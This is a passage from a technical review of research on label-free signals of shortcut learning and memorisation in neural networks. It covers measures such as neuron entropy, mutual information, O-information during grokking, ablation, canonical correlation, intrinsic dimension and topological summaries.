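| NICO++ | Each animal has its own context in the unbalanced set | Apparently the evaluation set, balanced across common contexts |

For Bias-in-Bios, Bansal and colleagues say they used the balanced examples for both evaluation and analysis. For NICO++, they describe the balanced evaluation set and then the activations, without mentioning any other data. For the two synthetic shortcuts, they probably used the validation sets, as they did in their label-noise experiments.

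So in at least one of the four experiments, and probably in all of them, they measured the networks that relied on a shortcut using data where the shortcut no longer worked as it had in training. The images and texts were of the same general kind as the training data, but they were OOD for those networks. Balancing also requires information that an evaluator may not have. For the biographies, the evaluator needs each person's gender and occupation, and someone must first suspect that gender is the shortcut.

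For example, suppose a network has 100 neurons, each either on or off. In network P, all 100 neurons respond to colour. In network Q, 50 respond to colour and 50 to shape. The two colours are equally common, and so are the two classes of shape. Two neurons that respond to the same feature always have an MI of 1 bit, while the MI between a colour neuron and a shape neuron depends on how often colour and shape agree in the data.

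| Examples where colour and shape agree | MI between a colour and a shape neuron | Mean MI, network P | Mean MI, network Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent (no shortcut) | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.49 bits |
| 75 per cent | 0.19 bits | 1 bit | 0.59 bits |
| 90 per cent | 0.53 bits | 1 bit | 0.76 bits |
| 100 per cent | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

On balanced data, MI clearly separates the network that learned only colour from the one that also learned shape. The gap shrinks as the shortcut becomes more reliable in the evaluator's data, and when the shortcut always holds, MI can't distinguish the two networks. An evaluator whose data contain no exceptions to the shortcut could therefore miss the same shortcuts that ordinary accuracy misses. Even a small share of exceptions helps to separate the networks, and natural data often contain some.

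Entropy should be less affected. A neuron that responds only to colour has the same entropy whether or not colour agrees with shape, as long as both colours are equally common. The same is true of a neuron that responds only to shape. Real neurons also take many values, and handwritten shapes vary much more than two fixed colours do, so a network that relies on colour might still have lower entropy when the shortcut always holds. MI might remain somewhat useful for the same reason. But entropy was less informative than MI on the biographies, the most realistic text experiment.

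This could be tested by running the Colored MNIST networks on held-out images coloured by the same rule as the training images and checking whether the trends in entropy and MI remain. Without that test, the results are evidence that entropy and MI can detect some shortcuts on unlabelled data where the shortcut no longer works, which is weaker than the claim about in-distribution data.

### Exceptions stored in a few neurons

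Averages could also miss a shortcut that affects only a few neurons. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Nature Communications*) reports something similar. Most of its analysis uses Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which landbirds usually appear on land and waterbirds on water, with the backgrounds swapped in the rest.

They trained ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, and measured its accuracy for each combination.

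| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.34% | 96.98% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.63% | 96.26% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.83% | 35.68% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.64% | 56.98% |

The network did much worse on the exceptions, and for them its test accuracy was also more than 12 points below its training accuracy. You and colleagues take that gap as a sign that it had memorised some of them. To locate the memorisation, they switched off one to three channels at a time. A channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. They chose the channels with the largest weights or those where a small change would affect the network's error most.

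Switching off three or fewer channels changed training accuracy by at most 2.15 percentage points for the two common groups, but by up to 11.96 points for the exceptions. Replacing the weights of these channels with small random values had a similar effect.

You et al. report that accuracy on new exceptions stayed relatively stable. If any damage would have changed more of the network's answers on the training exceptions because it was less sure about them to begin with, accuracy on new exceptions should have fallen too. The stable accuracy therefore makes it more plausible that the channels helped store particular training images.

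You et al. also fine-tuned networks to produce features similar to those of a copy without the most critical 0.01 per cent of neurons. Accuracy on the worst group improved for both models on both datasets. The fine-tuning changed other parts of the training too, including the loss function, so the improvement is only indirect evidence about what those neurons do.

The abstract refers to "spurious features in a small set of neurons", but these experiments mostly concern the examples where the shortcut fails. You and colleagues think the network as a whole handles the common examples, while a few neurons matter much more for the exceptions. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes networks that learn a simple explanation for most of the data and memorise whatever deviates from it. On this account, the shortcut is widespread enough to affect an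 average, which fits Bansal and colleagues' results, but the memorised exceptions are not.

A few channels have little effect on mean entropy or mean MI. ResNet-50 has 26,560 channels in its convolutional layers. If each channel counted as one neuron, and the entropy of three of them rose from zero to the maximum of 4.61 nats, the mean entropy would rise by only about 0.0005 nats. Mean MI would hardly change either, because those three channels would be in only about 0.02 per cent of all pairs. Even if all three were in a single layer of 2,048 channels, that layer's mean entropy would rise by less than 0.01 nats.

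Looking only at the last layers wouldn't necessarily help, because You et al. found critical channels spread over several early layers. *FairDropout* (2025) reviews earlier work that located memorisation mainly in later layers, and more recent findings by Maini et al. that it can occur at any depth. It also cites studies in which single neurons specialise in patterns often tied to shortcuts. If a network encoded the shortcut itself in a handful of such neurons, mean entropy and mean MI would probably fail to detect that too.

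## Memorised training examples: high entropy and low mutual information

Shuffling the training labels creates the opposite problem from a shortcut. Two nearly identical handwritten sevens may now be labelled 7 and 2. A neuron that responds to sevens in general has the same activation for both, so the network needs neurons that respond to small, accidental differences between images.

Neurons with similar activations help little in storing arbitrary labels, because together they distinguish few examples. Ten on/off neurons that always switch together can produce only two patterns, while ten that switch independently can produce 1,024. A neuron also separates more examples if its activations spread widely than if they stay close to one value. Storing arbitrary labels should therefore raise the entropy of each neuron's activations and lower the mutual information between neurons.

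Bansal and colleagues first saw this pattern in a toy task with two concentric circles. A network trained on shuffled labels had higher entropies than one trained on the true labels, and most pairs of its neurons had low mutual information.

### Shuffled digits and film reviews

They then shuffled a fraction beta of the training labels in two larger datasets, setting beta to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For Shuffled MNIST, they trained ten three-layer MLPs at each value of beta for 200 epochs (passes through the 50,000 training images). For Shuffled IMDb, they fine-tuned DistilBERT five times at each value for 20 epochs on 25,000 reviews.

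They computed the activations on held-out images and reviews from the original datasets. Shuffling changes only the labels, so these examples are in-distribution, which was probably not true of the data in the shortcut experiments.

Both networks followed the predicted trend, but in different ways:

- **MLP on digits.** Entropy rose distinctly at beta = 0.25. With more noise it kept rising in the second and third layers but stayed level in the first. At every beta above zero, more pairs of first-layer neurons had low MI than in the network trained on clean labels.
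- **DistilBERT on reviews.** Entropy was about the same with little or no shuffling and rose only at high beta. MI in the first layer shifted gradually towards lower values as beta increased.

Validation accuracy fell as beta rose, which Bansal and colleagues take as confirmation that the networks memorised more. This is weak evidence at the highest values of beta, because a network trained on fully shuffled labels would do no better than guessing on validation data even if it had memorised nothing. Accuracy on the shuffled training labels would measure memorisation more directly.

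Bansal and colleagues speculate that DistilBERT's entropy rises late because of its pre-training. They cite work suggesting that pre-trained weights constrain the model during fine-tuning, so it may keep learning about sentiment despite some wrong labels. They didn't test this explanation. All their DistilBERT models were pre-trained, and an obvious test would be to train one from random weights on the same shuffled reviews.

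The number of classes may also contribute. If the shuffled labels are reassigned at random, about one in ten digits still gets its correct label, compared with about half of the reviews.

| Beta | Wrong labels, ten digits | Wrong labels, positive or negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 67.5% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 50% |

At the same beta, the share of wrong labels was therefore just over half as large for DistilBERT. It also trained on half as many examples, so it had about 28 per cent as many wrong labels to memorise, and it trained for a tenth as many epochs.

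The gradual shift in MI doesn't quite fit the pre-training explanation. If pre-training had kept DistilBERT from storing noise at low beta, MI should have stayed level too. Perhaps the model did store some of the noise, and MI is more sensitive to it than entropy is.

### Do entropy and MI only measure complexity?

A network that stores arbitrary labels has to compute a complicated function. Storing 50,000 random choices among ten digits takes about 166,000 bits, or 0.9 bits for each of the MLP's 184,000 weights, whereas a rule about colour takes very few bits. Entropy and MI might therefore just be indirect measures of the function's complexity.

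Bansal and colleagues checked this on shuffled digits with the same three norms they used on coloured digits. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and the path norm combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. The table gives absolute Pearson correlations, where 1 means the points lie on a straight line.

| Compared with | Entropy, Colored MNIST | MI, Colored MNIST | Entropy, Shuffled MNIST | MI, Shuffled MNIST |
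|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Path norm | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Validation accuracy | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

On Shuffled MNIST, entropy and MI follow the norms more closely than they follow validation accuracy. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the two measures may approximate complexity when networks memorise examples, but capture something more when networks learn shortcuts.

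The high correlations don't prove that entropy and MI carry no information beyond the norms. Any two quantities that rise or fall steadily with beta will correlate strongly across networks trained at different betas, even if they measure different things. Comparing the ten networks trained at the same beta would be more informative.

The IMDb results give some evidence that entropy and MI differ from at least one norm. The Frobenius norm ranks the IMDb models in exactly the opposite direction from the digit networks, while entropy, MI and the 2-norm keep the same direction. For the small digit networks, however, an evaluator who only wanted to detect label noise could probably have used the weights alone.

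The complexity account also explains why entropy is hard to interpret on its own. A shortcut is simpler than the intended rule, and memorised examples are more complex, so a network that generalises should fall between the two. High entropy therefore suggests better generalisation when the main risk is that the network learns a shortcut, but worse generalisation when the main risk is that it memorises noisy labels.

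### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but starts to generalise only much later, often with a sudden jump in test accuracy. Researchers can therefore compare memorisation with generalisation in one network on one training set. However, the network is usually memorising correct labels rather than shuffled ones. Bansal and colleagues suggest tracking neuron diversity during training but leave this to future work.

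In *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, Tan and Huang (2023) tracked a different kind of mutual information during training. They used a three-layer MLP on MNIST and a small transformer on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. They trained the transformer on 30 per cent of the possible pairs of a and b.

Their MI compares two layers rather than two neurons:

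1. Add a little random noise to each of n training inputs and run them through the network.
2. For each input, take the list of first-layer outputs and scale it to length 1. Do the same for the final outputs.
3. For each of the two layers, make an n × n table of how similar each input's list is to every other's. Call the tables R₁ and R₂.
4. Calculate the MI from the entropies of the tables, where ⊙ means multiplying them entry by entry.

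I(R₁; R₂) = H(R₁) + H(R₂) − H(R₁ ⊙ R₂), with H(R) = −tr[(R/n) log(R/n)]

Here tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. H is calculated without labels. It is zero if a layer gives every input the same output, and log n if the outputs are completely unrelated.

In both tasks, this MI and the entropy of the output table changed sharply when test accuracy jumped. The weight norm usually started to fall earlier. This difference in timing is some evidence that norms and information measures reflect different things, even though they moved together across the Shuffled MNIST networks. But Tan and Huang's quantities differ enough from Bansal and colleagues' that the result doesn't transfer directly.

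Tan and Huang also proposed a way to predict grokking before training accuracy reaches 100 per cent. They compared the MI with and without the added noise, and hypothesised that the network will grok if the difference is very small or falls sharply. They proved that the difference must be small if noise changes the network's outputs little, but the evidence that this difference predicts grokking comes mainly from the two tasks.

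Grokking may not be limited to small networks. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports "local" grokking during the pre-training of large language models, and proposes measures for monitoring generalisation without benchmark tests.

### Redundancy and synergy

O-information can detect some of the dependence that pairwise MI misses. According to *Quantifying High-order Interdependencies via Multivariate Extensions of the Mutual Information* (2019), it indicates whether redundancy or synergy dominates. Redundancy means that three or more neurons have copies of the same information, while synergy means that the information is available only from the group as a whole.

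For a group Z of n neurons, O-information is

Ω(Z) = (n − 2) H(Z) + Σⱼ [H(Zⱼ) − H(Z without Zⱼ)]

The value is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy dominates. Three simple groups of on/off neurons show how this measure differs from pairwise MI. Each neuron is on half the time.

| Three neurons | Joint entropy | MI of each pair | O-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
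| All independent | 3 bits | 0 | 0 |
| Third is on when exactly one of the other two is | 2 bits | 0 | −1 bit |

Pairwise MI can't distinguish the last two groups, but O-information can. However, O-information measures the balance between redundancy and synergy, so it is zero both when neither is present and when the two cancel out. For this reason, Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend reporting it together with a measure of the total dependence.

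Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, used O-information to track grokking in addition modulo 97. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 250 neurons on 40 per cent of the data, using five random seeds per setting. They grouped the neurons into ten clusters and calculated O-information for all 1,013 combinations of two or more clusters. They used the lowest value to measure synergy and the highest to measure redundancy.

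This calculation doesn't use labels either. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance* (Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia, 2022), did include them and found mostly redundancy in the first layer of MNIST networks and mostly synergy in the last.

In the grokking study, training with low weight decay (a weak pull of the weights towards zero) went through five phases.

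| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | Low | High | |
| Emergence | Rises | Falls | Test loss (a measure of error) peaks |
| Divergence | Falls | Falls | Test loss has a small peak |
| Delayed emergence | Rises rapidly | Rises rapidly | |
| Decoupling | Falls | Rises | Test accuracy rises |

With stronger weight decay, the network went straight from emergence to decoupling and generalised sooner.

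Clauw and colleagues also suggest that an early peak in synergy predicts grokking. Networks with a weight decay of 0.1 or 2 had such a peak and later generalised, while those with a weight decay of 10 or 50 had lower synergy and never generalised. They found a similar contrast when they varied the size of the starting weights. They consider these results preliminary and call for more models and statistical tests.

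Their evidence that synergy causes generalisation is weaker. They retrained the most synergistic neurons with all others set to zero, and these smaller networks still grokked. But in the settings that led directly to emergence, the neurons outside the synergistic group performed similarly to the synergistic ones when trained alone.

Their entropy estimate is also a problem. They transform each variable to follow a normal distribution and then treat the whole group as jointly normal, so the result depends only on correlations between pairs. The third group in the table of on/off neurons has no such correlations, so its estimated O-information would be about zero. The method can detect some kinds of synergy, such as when one variable is the sum of two others, but it misses the kind that pairwise MI can't detect at all.

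### The 2026 conjecture

Riedl and Rosas restate the idea as a conjecture that redundancy dominates while a network memorises and abruptly gives way to synergy when the network generalises. They reason that redundant information gives training a clear direction from the start. A synergistic solution helps only once many weights are coordinated, so training makes little progress towards it until it finds such a combination by chance.

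They say the conjecture would be confirmed if the O-information of the hidden layer switched from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy, and if penalising synergy delayed the jump. It would be falsified if O-information changed smoothly with training accuracy.

Riedl and Rosas cite the 2024 experiments by Clauw and colleagues as partial support, but the timing fits poorly. Synergy rose before generalisation, but it fell and redundancy rose while test accuracy was climbing. Clauw and colleagues also tracked the highest and lowest values across many combinations and rescaled each separately, so we can't tell from their plots whether the layer as a whole changed sign.

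The conjecture also seems to conflict with Bansal and colleagues' results. For three neurons, O-information can be positive only if every pair shares some information. A network dominated by redundancy should therefore have fairly high pairwise MI, but their networks that stored shuffled labels had low MI. The conjecture and the results could both be true, since storing correct answers to additions may require less diversity than storing random labels. Measuring MI between neurons before and after grokking would help to settle this, but neither Tan and Huang nor Clauw and colleagues did so.

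### Small changes to existing neurons

Storing wrong labels doesn't always require new activation patterns. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small language models from scratch on two reasoning tasks with 5 per cent of the training answers wrong. One task was adding four-digit numbers, with 40,000 training examples. The other was answering questions that require combining two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?"

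The models generalised before they memorised, the reverse of grokking. By step 4,000, the addition model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled training examples, although it had never seen their correct answers. After step 5,000, it began to memorise their wrong answers. By the end of training, both models gave the wrong answers they had been trained on almost perfectly, and were also almost perfect on clean training examples and new questions.

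Even then, the models kept computing the correct answer internally. Du and colleagues read off the first digit the addition model would give if it stopped at an earlier layer. On mislabelled examples, the second layer gave the correct digit about half the time and the memorised digit about 10 per cent of the time. The third layer gave the correct digit about 0 per cent of the time and the memorised digit about 100 per cent of the time.

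Memorisation also depended on the reasoning steps. To work out the answer to the question about Adam, the model has to identify his mentor and then the mentor's crush. When Du and colleagues removed the mentor's identity from the activations, recall of the memorised wrong answer also became substantially worse, even though a model that had stored that answer could in principle recall it without identifying the mentor.

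Individual neurons in the addition model kept largely consistent activation patterns after memorisation, but the patterns became noisier. For example, the neuron that mattered most for memorising "3536 + 4028 = 6108" initially responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000, a range that includes the correct answer, 7,564. After memorisation it still generally did so, but its activation for this one addition had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18.

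Du and colleagues then put the earlier activations back into the later model, one layer at a time. In the higher layers, this sharply reduced recall of the wrong answers but only slightly affected new additions. The small shifts in activation therefore help store the wrong answers.

Du and colleagues did not compute entropy or mutual information, but their findings suggest that averages over neurons could miss this sort of memorisation. If a neuron changed its output only for the memorised examples, unlabelled held-out data wouldn't reveal the change. Some of the change does seem to spread to other inputs, because they saw the noisier patterns on additions outside the training set. But the important changes were mostly in the higher layers, so an average over the whole network would dilute them.

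MI may be more sensitive than entropy to such changes. Suppose two on/off neurons always agree and are each on half the time. If one then gives the opposite output on a random 5 per cent of examples, its entropy is still 1 bit, but the MI between the two falls from 1 bit to 0.71. This might be why DistilBERT's MI shifted gradually with beta while its entropy stayed level at first. The effect would be smaller for neurons that shared little information to begin with.

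Missing this kind of memorisation may not matter much for choosing between models, since the addition model was still almost perfect on new questions. It matters more for finding out whether a model has stored any wrong labels. Du and colleagues got similar results with 2 and 10 per cent of the answers wrong, but Bansal and colleagues tried no noise level below a beta of 0.25, so it is unclear whether entropy and MI can detect the smaller amounts.

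## Rank, dimension and correlation structure as signs of memorisation

Entropy describes one neuron at a time and MI describes pairs. Other researchers have studied a layer's activations as a whole, measuring how many patterns it takes to reproduce them, how many neurons a network can lose, how closely a layer resembles the same layer in another network, and what shape the correlations between neurons form.

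Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2023 and uses image classifiers that are small by today's standards. The experiments either corrupted the training labels or compared accuracy on ordinary held-out data, so the results concern overfitting and example-level memorisation rather than shortcuts.

### From ReLU masks to non-negative rank

Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, start from the zeros that ReLU produces. Each input switches on some of a layer's neurons and leaves the rest at zero. This on/off pattern is the input's mask. If X is a table with one row per input and W holds the layer's weights, the activations are

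A = max(XW, 0)

When every input in a batch has the same mask, the layer is linear for that batch, because deleting the neurons that are off would make the ReLU unnecessary. The more complicated the table of masks, the further the layer is from linear.

One way to measure this is to count rectangles. A rectangle is a group of inputs and a group of neurons such that all those neurons are on for all those inputs. If every mask is the same, one rectangle covers all the "on" cells. The following masks need more:

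| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No two inputs share more than one neuron, so a rectangle can cover at most two of the eight "on" cells, and it takes four rectangles to cover them all.

The non-negative rank of A is the smallest k for which A = UV, where U has k columns, V has k rows and neither contains a negative number. Each activation is then a sum of k terms:

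Aᵢⱼ = Uᵢ₁V₁ⱼ + … + UᵢₖVₖⱼ

No term can cancel another, so neuron j is on for input i exactly when at least one term is positive. Each term is positive on a rectangle formed by the inputs with a positive entry in one column of U and the neurons with a positive entry in the matching row of V. Together, the k rectangles cover all the "on" cells and no others. The non-negative rank is therefore at least the smallest number of rectangles that can do this, which is four in the example.

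Ordinary rank can be lower because it allows negative numbers. In the table, row 4 equals row 1 minus row 2 plus row 3, so three patterns are enough. This helps explain why principal component analysis (PCA), a standard compression method that also allows negative numbers, is less sensitive to complicated masks.

Complicated masks force a high non-negative rank, but a high rank doesn't prove that the masks are complicated. For example, two inputs with activations (1, 2) and (2, 1) have the same mask, but the matrix they form has a non-negative rank of 2.

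### The rank-against-accuracy curve

Computing the non-negative rank exactly is intractable for large tables, and tiny activations would distort it anyway. Collins and colleagues instead test how much compression the network tolerates:

1. Run a batch of images from one class, for example 50 images, through the network and record a layer's activations.
2. Find the closest approximation to them with a non-negative rank of at most k.
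3. Put the approximation in place of the real activations, run the rest of the network and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat for other values of k, plot accuracy against k and take the area under the curve.

A large area means that a few patterns are enough to keep the network accurate. Each batch contains a single class because a network has to be non-linear to separate different classes, whereas images of the same class should have similar activations by the deeper layers. Collins and colleagues take dissimilar activations within a class at that depth as evidence of memorisation.

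Sixty eleven-layer networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. In the early layers, all the networks except those with entirely random labels behaved alike. In most of the deeper layers, more label noise meant a smaller area, and in the last convolutional layer the images of each class clustered together again. With entirely random labels, these stages occurred in earlier layers, so comparing networks at a single layer can put them in the wrong order.

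Some of this effect may come from how Collins and colleagues grouped the images into batches. They don't specify which labels they used, but if they used the random training labels, each "class" would be a mixture of frogs, ships and so on, and its activations would be varied in any network.

Their test without label noise avoids this problem. They trained 96 CIFAR-10 networks with different batch sizes, optimisers and amounts of weight decay, and compared the area under each curve with the network's generalisation error. The correlation was −0.82 for non-negative factorisation and −0.61 for random ablation, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero. The paper gives the figure for PCA as "-.064", apparently a misprint for −0.64.

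They also tried early stopping, which means ending training before the network starts to generalise worse. In three training runs of about 20 epochs each, the first peak in the area almost coincided with the minimum in test loss. This is encouraging, but they ran only three networks, all on one dataset. They also smoothed the curves over two epochs on either side, which is a wide window given that the test error began to rise after only about five epochs.

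The evaluator needs labels to sort the images into classes and to measure accuracy. The evaluator could perhaps use the network's own predictions instead, grouping images by predicted class and counting how many predictions change under compression. This would give the same result on training images that the network classifies perfectly, but it might not on unlabelled held-out images, because a poor network would put some of them in the wrong class.

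### Reliance on single directions

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues had already used random ablation to test for memorisation in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They set more and more of a network's units (neurons or, in a convolutional network, whole channels) to zero in random order and plotted its accuracy. They reasoned that a network that memorises uses more of its capacity, so removing a random unit is more likely to lower its accuracy.

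This fits with what Bansal and colleagues later found about MI. If neurons share little information, few of them can compensate for a missing one.

Networks trained on corrupted labels lost accuracy faster in a small MLP on MNIST, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. However, more label corruption did not always lead to a faster loss. Adding random noise to every unit gave a similar result on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

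Morcos and colleagues then studied networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in starting weights, data order and learning rate, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. In a separate set of 192 networks with 96 different training settings, the area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

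They used this second set to simulate model selection by repeatedly drawing 48 of the 96 settings at random and picking the one with the largest area each time.

| The chosen setting was | Using ablation | Picking at random |
|---|---|---|
| The best of the 48 | 13% | 2% |
| In the top five | 83% | 10% |
| In the top ten | 98% | 21% |

The chosen model's test accuracy was on average only about 1 point below that of the best available model. Of the results in this section, this is the most relevant to choosing between models. The method still requires labels, because the curve plots accuracy. Morcos and colleagues used training accuracy in the label-noise experiments, so held-out labels are not always necessary.

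The training method can also change the score. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made networks withstand ablation up to the fraction of units it dropped, even when they were trained on random labels. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, made networks much more robust to ablation throughout. A difference in score between a model trained with either technique and one trained without it would therefore partly reflect the technique.

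Collins and colleagues report a result in their appendix that complicates the interpretation. Instead of removing random neurons, they removed the main patterns found by PCA or non-negative factorisation and passed on only what was left. The networks with no forced memorisation were then the most vulnerable. (The heading of one figure caption states the opposite, but the text is clear.)

The two findings are compatible. Suppose 100 neurons carry the same signal. Removing 50 of them at random leaves the signal intact, but removing the pattern they share destroys it. A network that generalises may therefore rely heavily on a few directions, as long as each direction is spread over many neurons. Random ablation probably measures something closer to redundancy between neurons than to reliance on single directions in general.

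### Similarity between separately trained networks

Memorisation can also show up in how much networks trained from different starting weights resemble one another. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) compares weighted sums of neurons rather than individual neurons, because neuron 5 in one network has no particular counterpart in another.

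Take two tables of activations, L₁ and L₂, recorded from two networks on the same inputs. Canonical correlation analysis looks for the weights w and s that make the two sums as strongly correlated as possible:

ρ₁ = corr(wᵀL₁, sᵀL₂)

It then finds another pair of sums, uncorrelated with the previous ones, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left. For example, suppose one network has neurons A and B and the other has neurons C = A + B and D = A − B. No neuron in one network matches a neuron in the other, but C + D = 2A and C − D = 2B, so both canonical correlations are 1.

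*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, lists the mean of these correlations as a standard similarity score. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio argue that a plain mean understates similarity, because many directions are noise that keeps changing after the network's accuracy has levelled off. They give each correlation a weight αᵢ according to how much of the first layer's activations it accounts for, with the weights adding up to 1. The distance between the layers is then

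d = 1 − Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ

Five networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and five with one fixed set of shuffled labels. In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels resembled each other much more than those trained on shuffled labels. Two networks that had memorised the same shuffled labels were no more similar to each other than to a network trained on the true labels. There seem to be more ways to store arbitrary labels than to learn the real classes.

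They also varied the width of networks trained on true labels. The distance between pairs of networks had a correlation of −0.96 with test accuracy, and they suggest that it could predict test performance without a validation set. But wider networks were both more similar and more accurate, so width alone, which an evaluator already knows, could account for much of this correlation.

Another result is harder to attribute to width, because it comes from 200 networks of identical design, trained with different learning rates. Comparing them by canonical correlation revealed five groups, which matched almost perfectly the groups that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues had found by ablation. The comparison therefore recovered, without labels, a grouping that had previously required measuring accuracy.

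The calculation uses only unlabelled inputs, but there should be many more inputs than neurons, since otherwise some sums will match by chance. The main drawback is having to train several networks with each set of settings. The average distance then describes the settings rather than any one network, so it would not help to choose among McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models, which all had the same settings.

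### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to describe where they lie. A curled-up thread in a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though the room has three dimensions. The intrinsic dimension of a layer's activations is often far smaller than its number of neurons. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (Gong, Boddeti and Jain, 2018) estimated an intrinsic dimension of 16 for a face-recognition network and 19 for an image classifier, both of which represent each image with 512 numbers.

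Ansuini and colleagues (2019) tracked this quantity from layer to layer in several image classifiers. *Topology and geometry of data manifold in deep learning* (Magai and Ayzenberg, 2022) reports that Ansuini's team related it to performance and to the generalisation gap (the difference between training and test accuracy), and concluded that the networks transform data into low-dimensional representations.

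One way to estimate the dimension is to connect the points with the shortest possible network of lines, known as a minimal spanning tree, and see how its total length grows as points are added. For n points spread over d dimensions, the length grows roughly as

n^((d − 1)/d)

The length barely increases when points are added on a line, but it doubles when the number of points on a flat surface is quadrupled. The evaluator measures the length for samples of different sizes, plots it against sample size on logarithmic scales, and calculates the dimension d = 1/(1 − β) from the slope β.

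*Deep neural networks architectures from the perspective of manifold learning* (Magai, 2023) compared this estimate with three others on artificial images. A generator produced the images while only a limited number of its inputs varied, so their true dimension can be no higher than that number.

| Estimator | Limit of 16 | Limit of 64 | Limit of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanning tree | 17.7 | 43.2 | 46.6 |
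| Two nearest neighbours | 20 | 38 | 36 |
| Maximum likelihood | 19 | 33 | 28 |
| Correlation dimension | 13.0 | 15.8 | 14.1 |

All four estimators give values well below the higher limits, probably because the number of examples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension. Three of them also give a lower value at a limit of 96 than at 64, which is a worse problem for ranking models. The dimension is usually small in the last layers, so the errors should matter less there.

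Stretching can also distort the estimated dimension. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) notes that if a network multiplies one coordinate by a large factor, the points look like a line and the measured dimension falls to about 1, even though no information is lost. Researchers are still working on the problem, for instance in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026).

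During training, Magai found that the dimension of the final output fell as test accuracy rose. This is weak evidence that dimension can rank models, since both quantities change steadily during training. Comparing finished models is more useful, but for that he used the length of the spanning tree in the last layer rather than the dimension. The correlation was −0.9 across 50 ResNets and −0.867 across 16 vision transformers.

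The text describes the ResNet figure as a correlation with the generalisation gap, but the captions refer to test accuracy. The captions are probably right, because a negative correlation with the gap would mean that networks with more compact classes generalise worse, the opposite of Magai's hypothesis. The ResNets also came in three depths that formed separate clusters, so part of the correlation may reflect depth.

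Another weakness of tree length is that, unlike intrinsic dimension, it depends on scale. Doubling all the activations in the last layer doubles the length without changing which class scores highest.

Neither calculation uses accuracy, and an evaluator could run both on unlabelled examples. But Magai and Ayzenberg, who had reported the ResNet result earlier, calculated the length separately for 350 training images of each class and then averaged the results, which requires labels. A tree through all the classes at once would include the gaps between them, which are probably larger in a good classifier.

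### The shape of the correlations between neurons

Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, use a graph in which each point is a neuron, or the average output of a channel. Two neurons are close if their activations are strongly correlated across the training examples. Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, define the distance as

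d(A, B) = 1 − |corr(A, B)|

Correlation is much cheaper to calculate than MI but detects only linear relationships.

Any single cut-off for "connected" would be arbitrary, so both groups raise the cut-off gradually from zero and record when clusters of neurons merge and when loops appear and fill in. Persistence is how long each cluster or loop lasts as the cut-off rises.

Suppose four neurons form a ring. Neighbours have a correlation of 0.6, so the distance between them is 0.4, and opposite neurons have a correlation of 0.3, so the distance between them is 0.7. When the cut-off reaches 0.4, the neighbours connect and a loop is born. At 0.7 the opposite neurons connect too, the ring fills with triangles and the loop dies. Its life is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, and its midlife, halfway between birth and death, is 0.55.

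Corneanu and colleagues averaged life and midlife over all the loops in a network and fitted a straight-line formula to networks whose generalisation gap they knew:

predicted gap = c₁ × life + c₂ × midlife + c₃

Subtracting the predicted gap from a new network's training accuracy gives an estimate of its test accuracy. Across tasks, the gap had an average correlation of −0.76 with life and 0.82 with midlife. When each result was left out in turn and predicted from the others, the average error was 8.45 points for recognising objects, 5.52 for facial movements and 4.60 for labelling every pixel of an image.

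They say this is as accurate as measuring the error on a labelled test set, which is far too generous. If a network is right half the time, 25 randomly chosen labelled images are enough to estimate its accuracy with an average error of about 8 points. The formula's errors also grew when it was applied to an unfamiliar dataset, ranging from 4.8 to 22.5 points for object recognition, depending on the network and the dataset.

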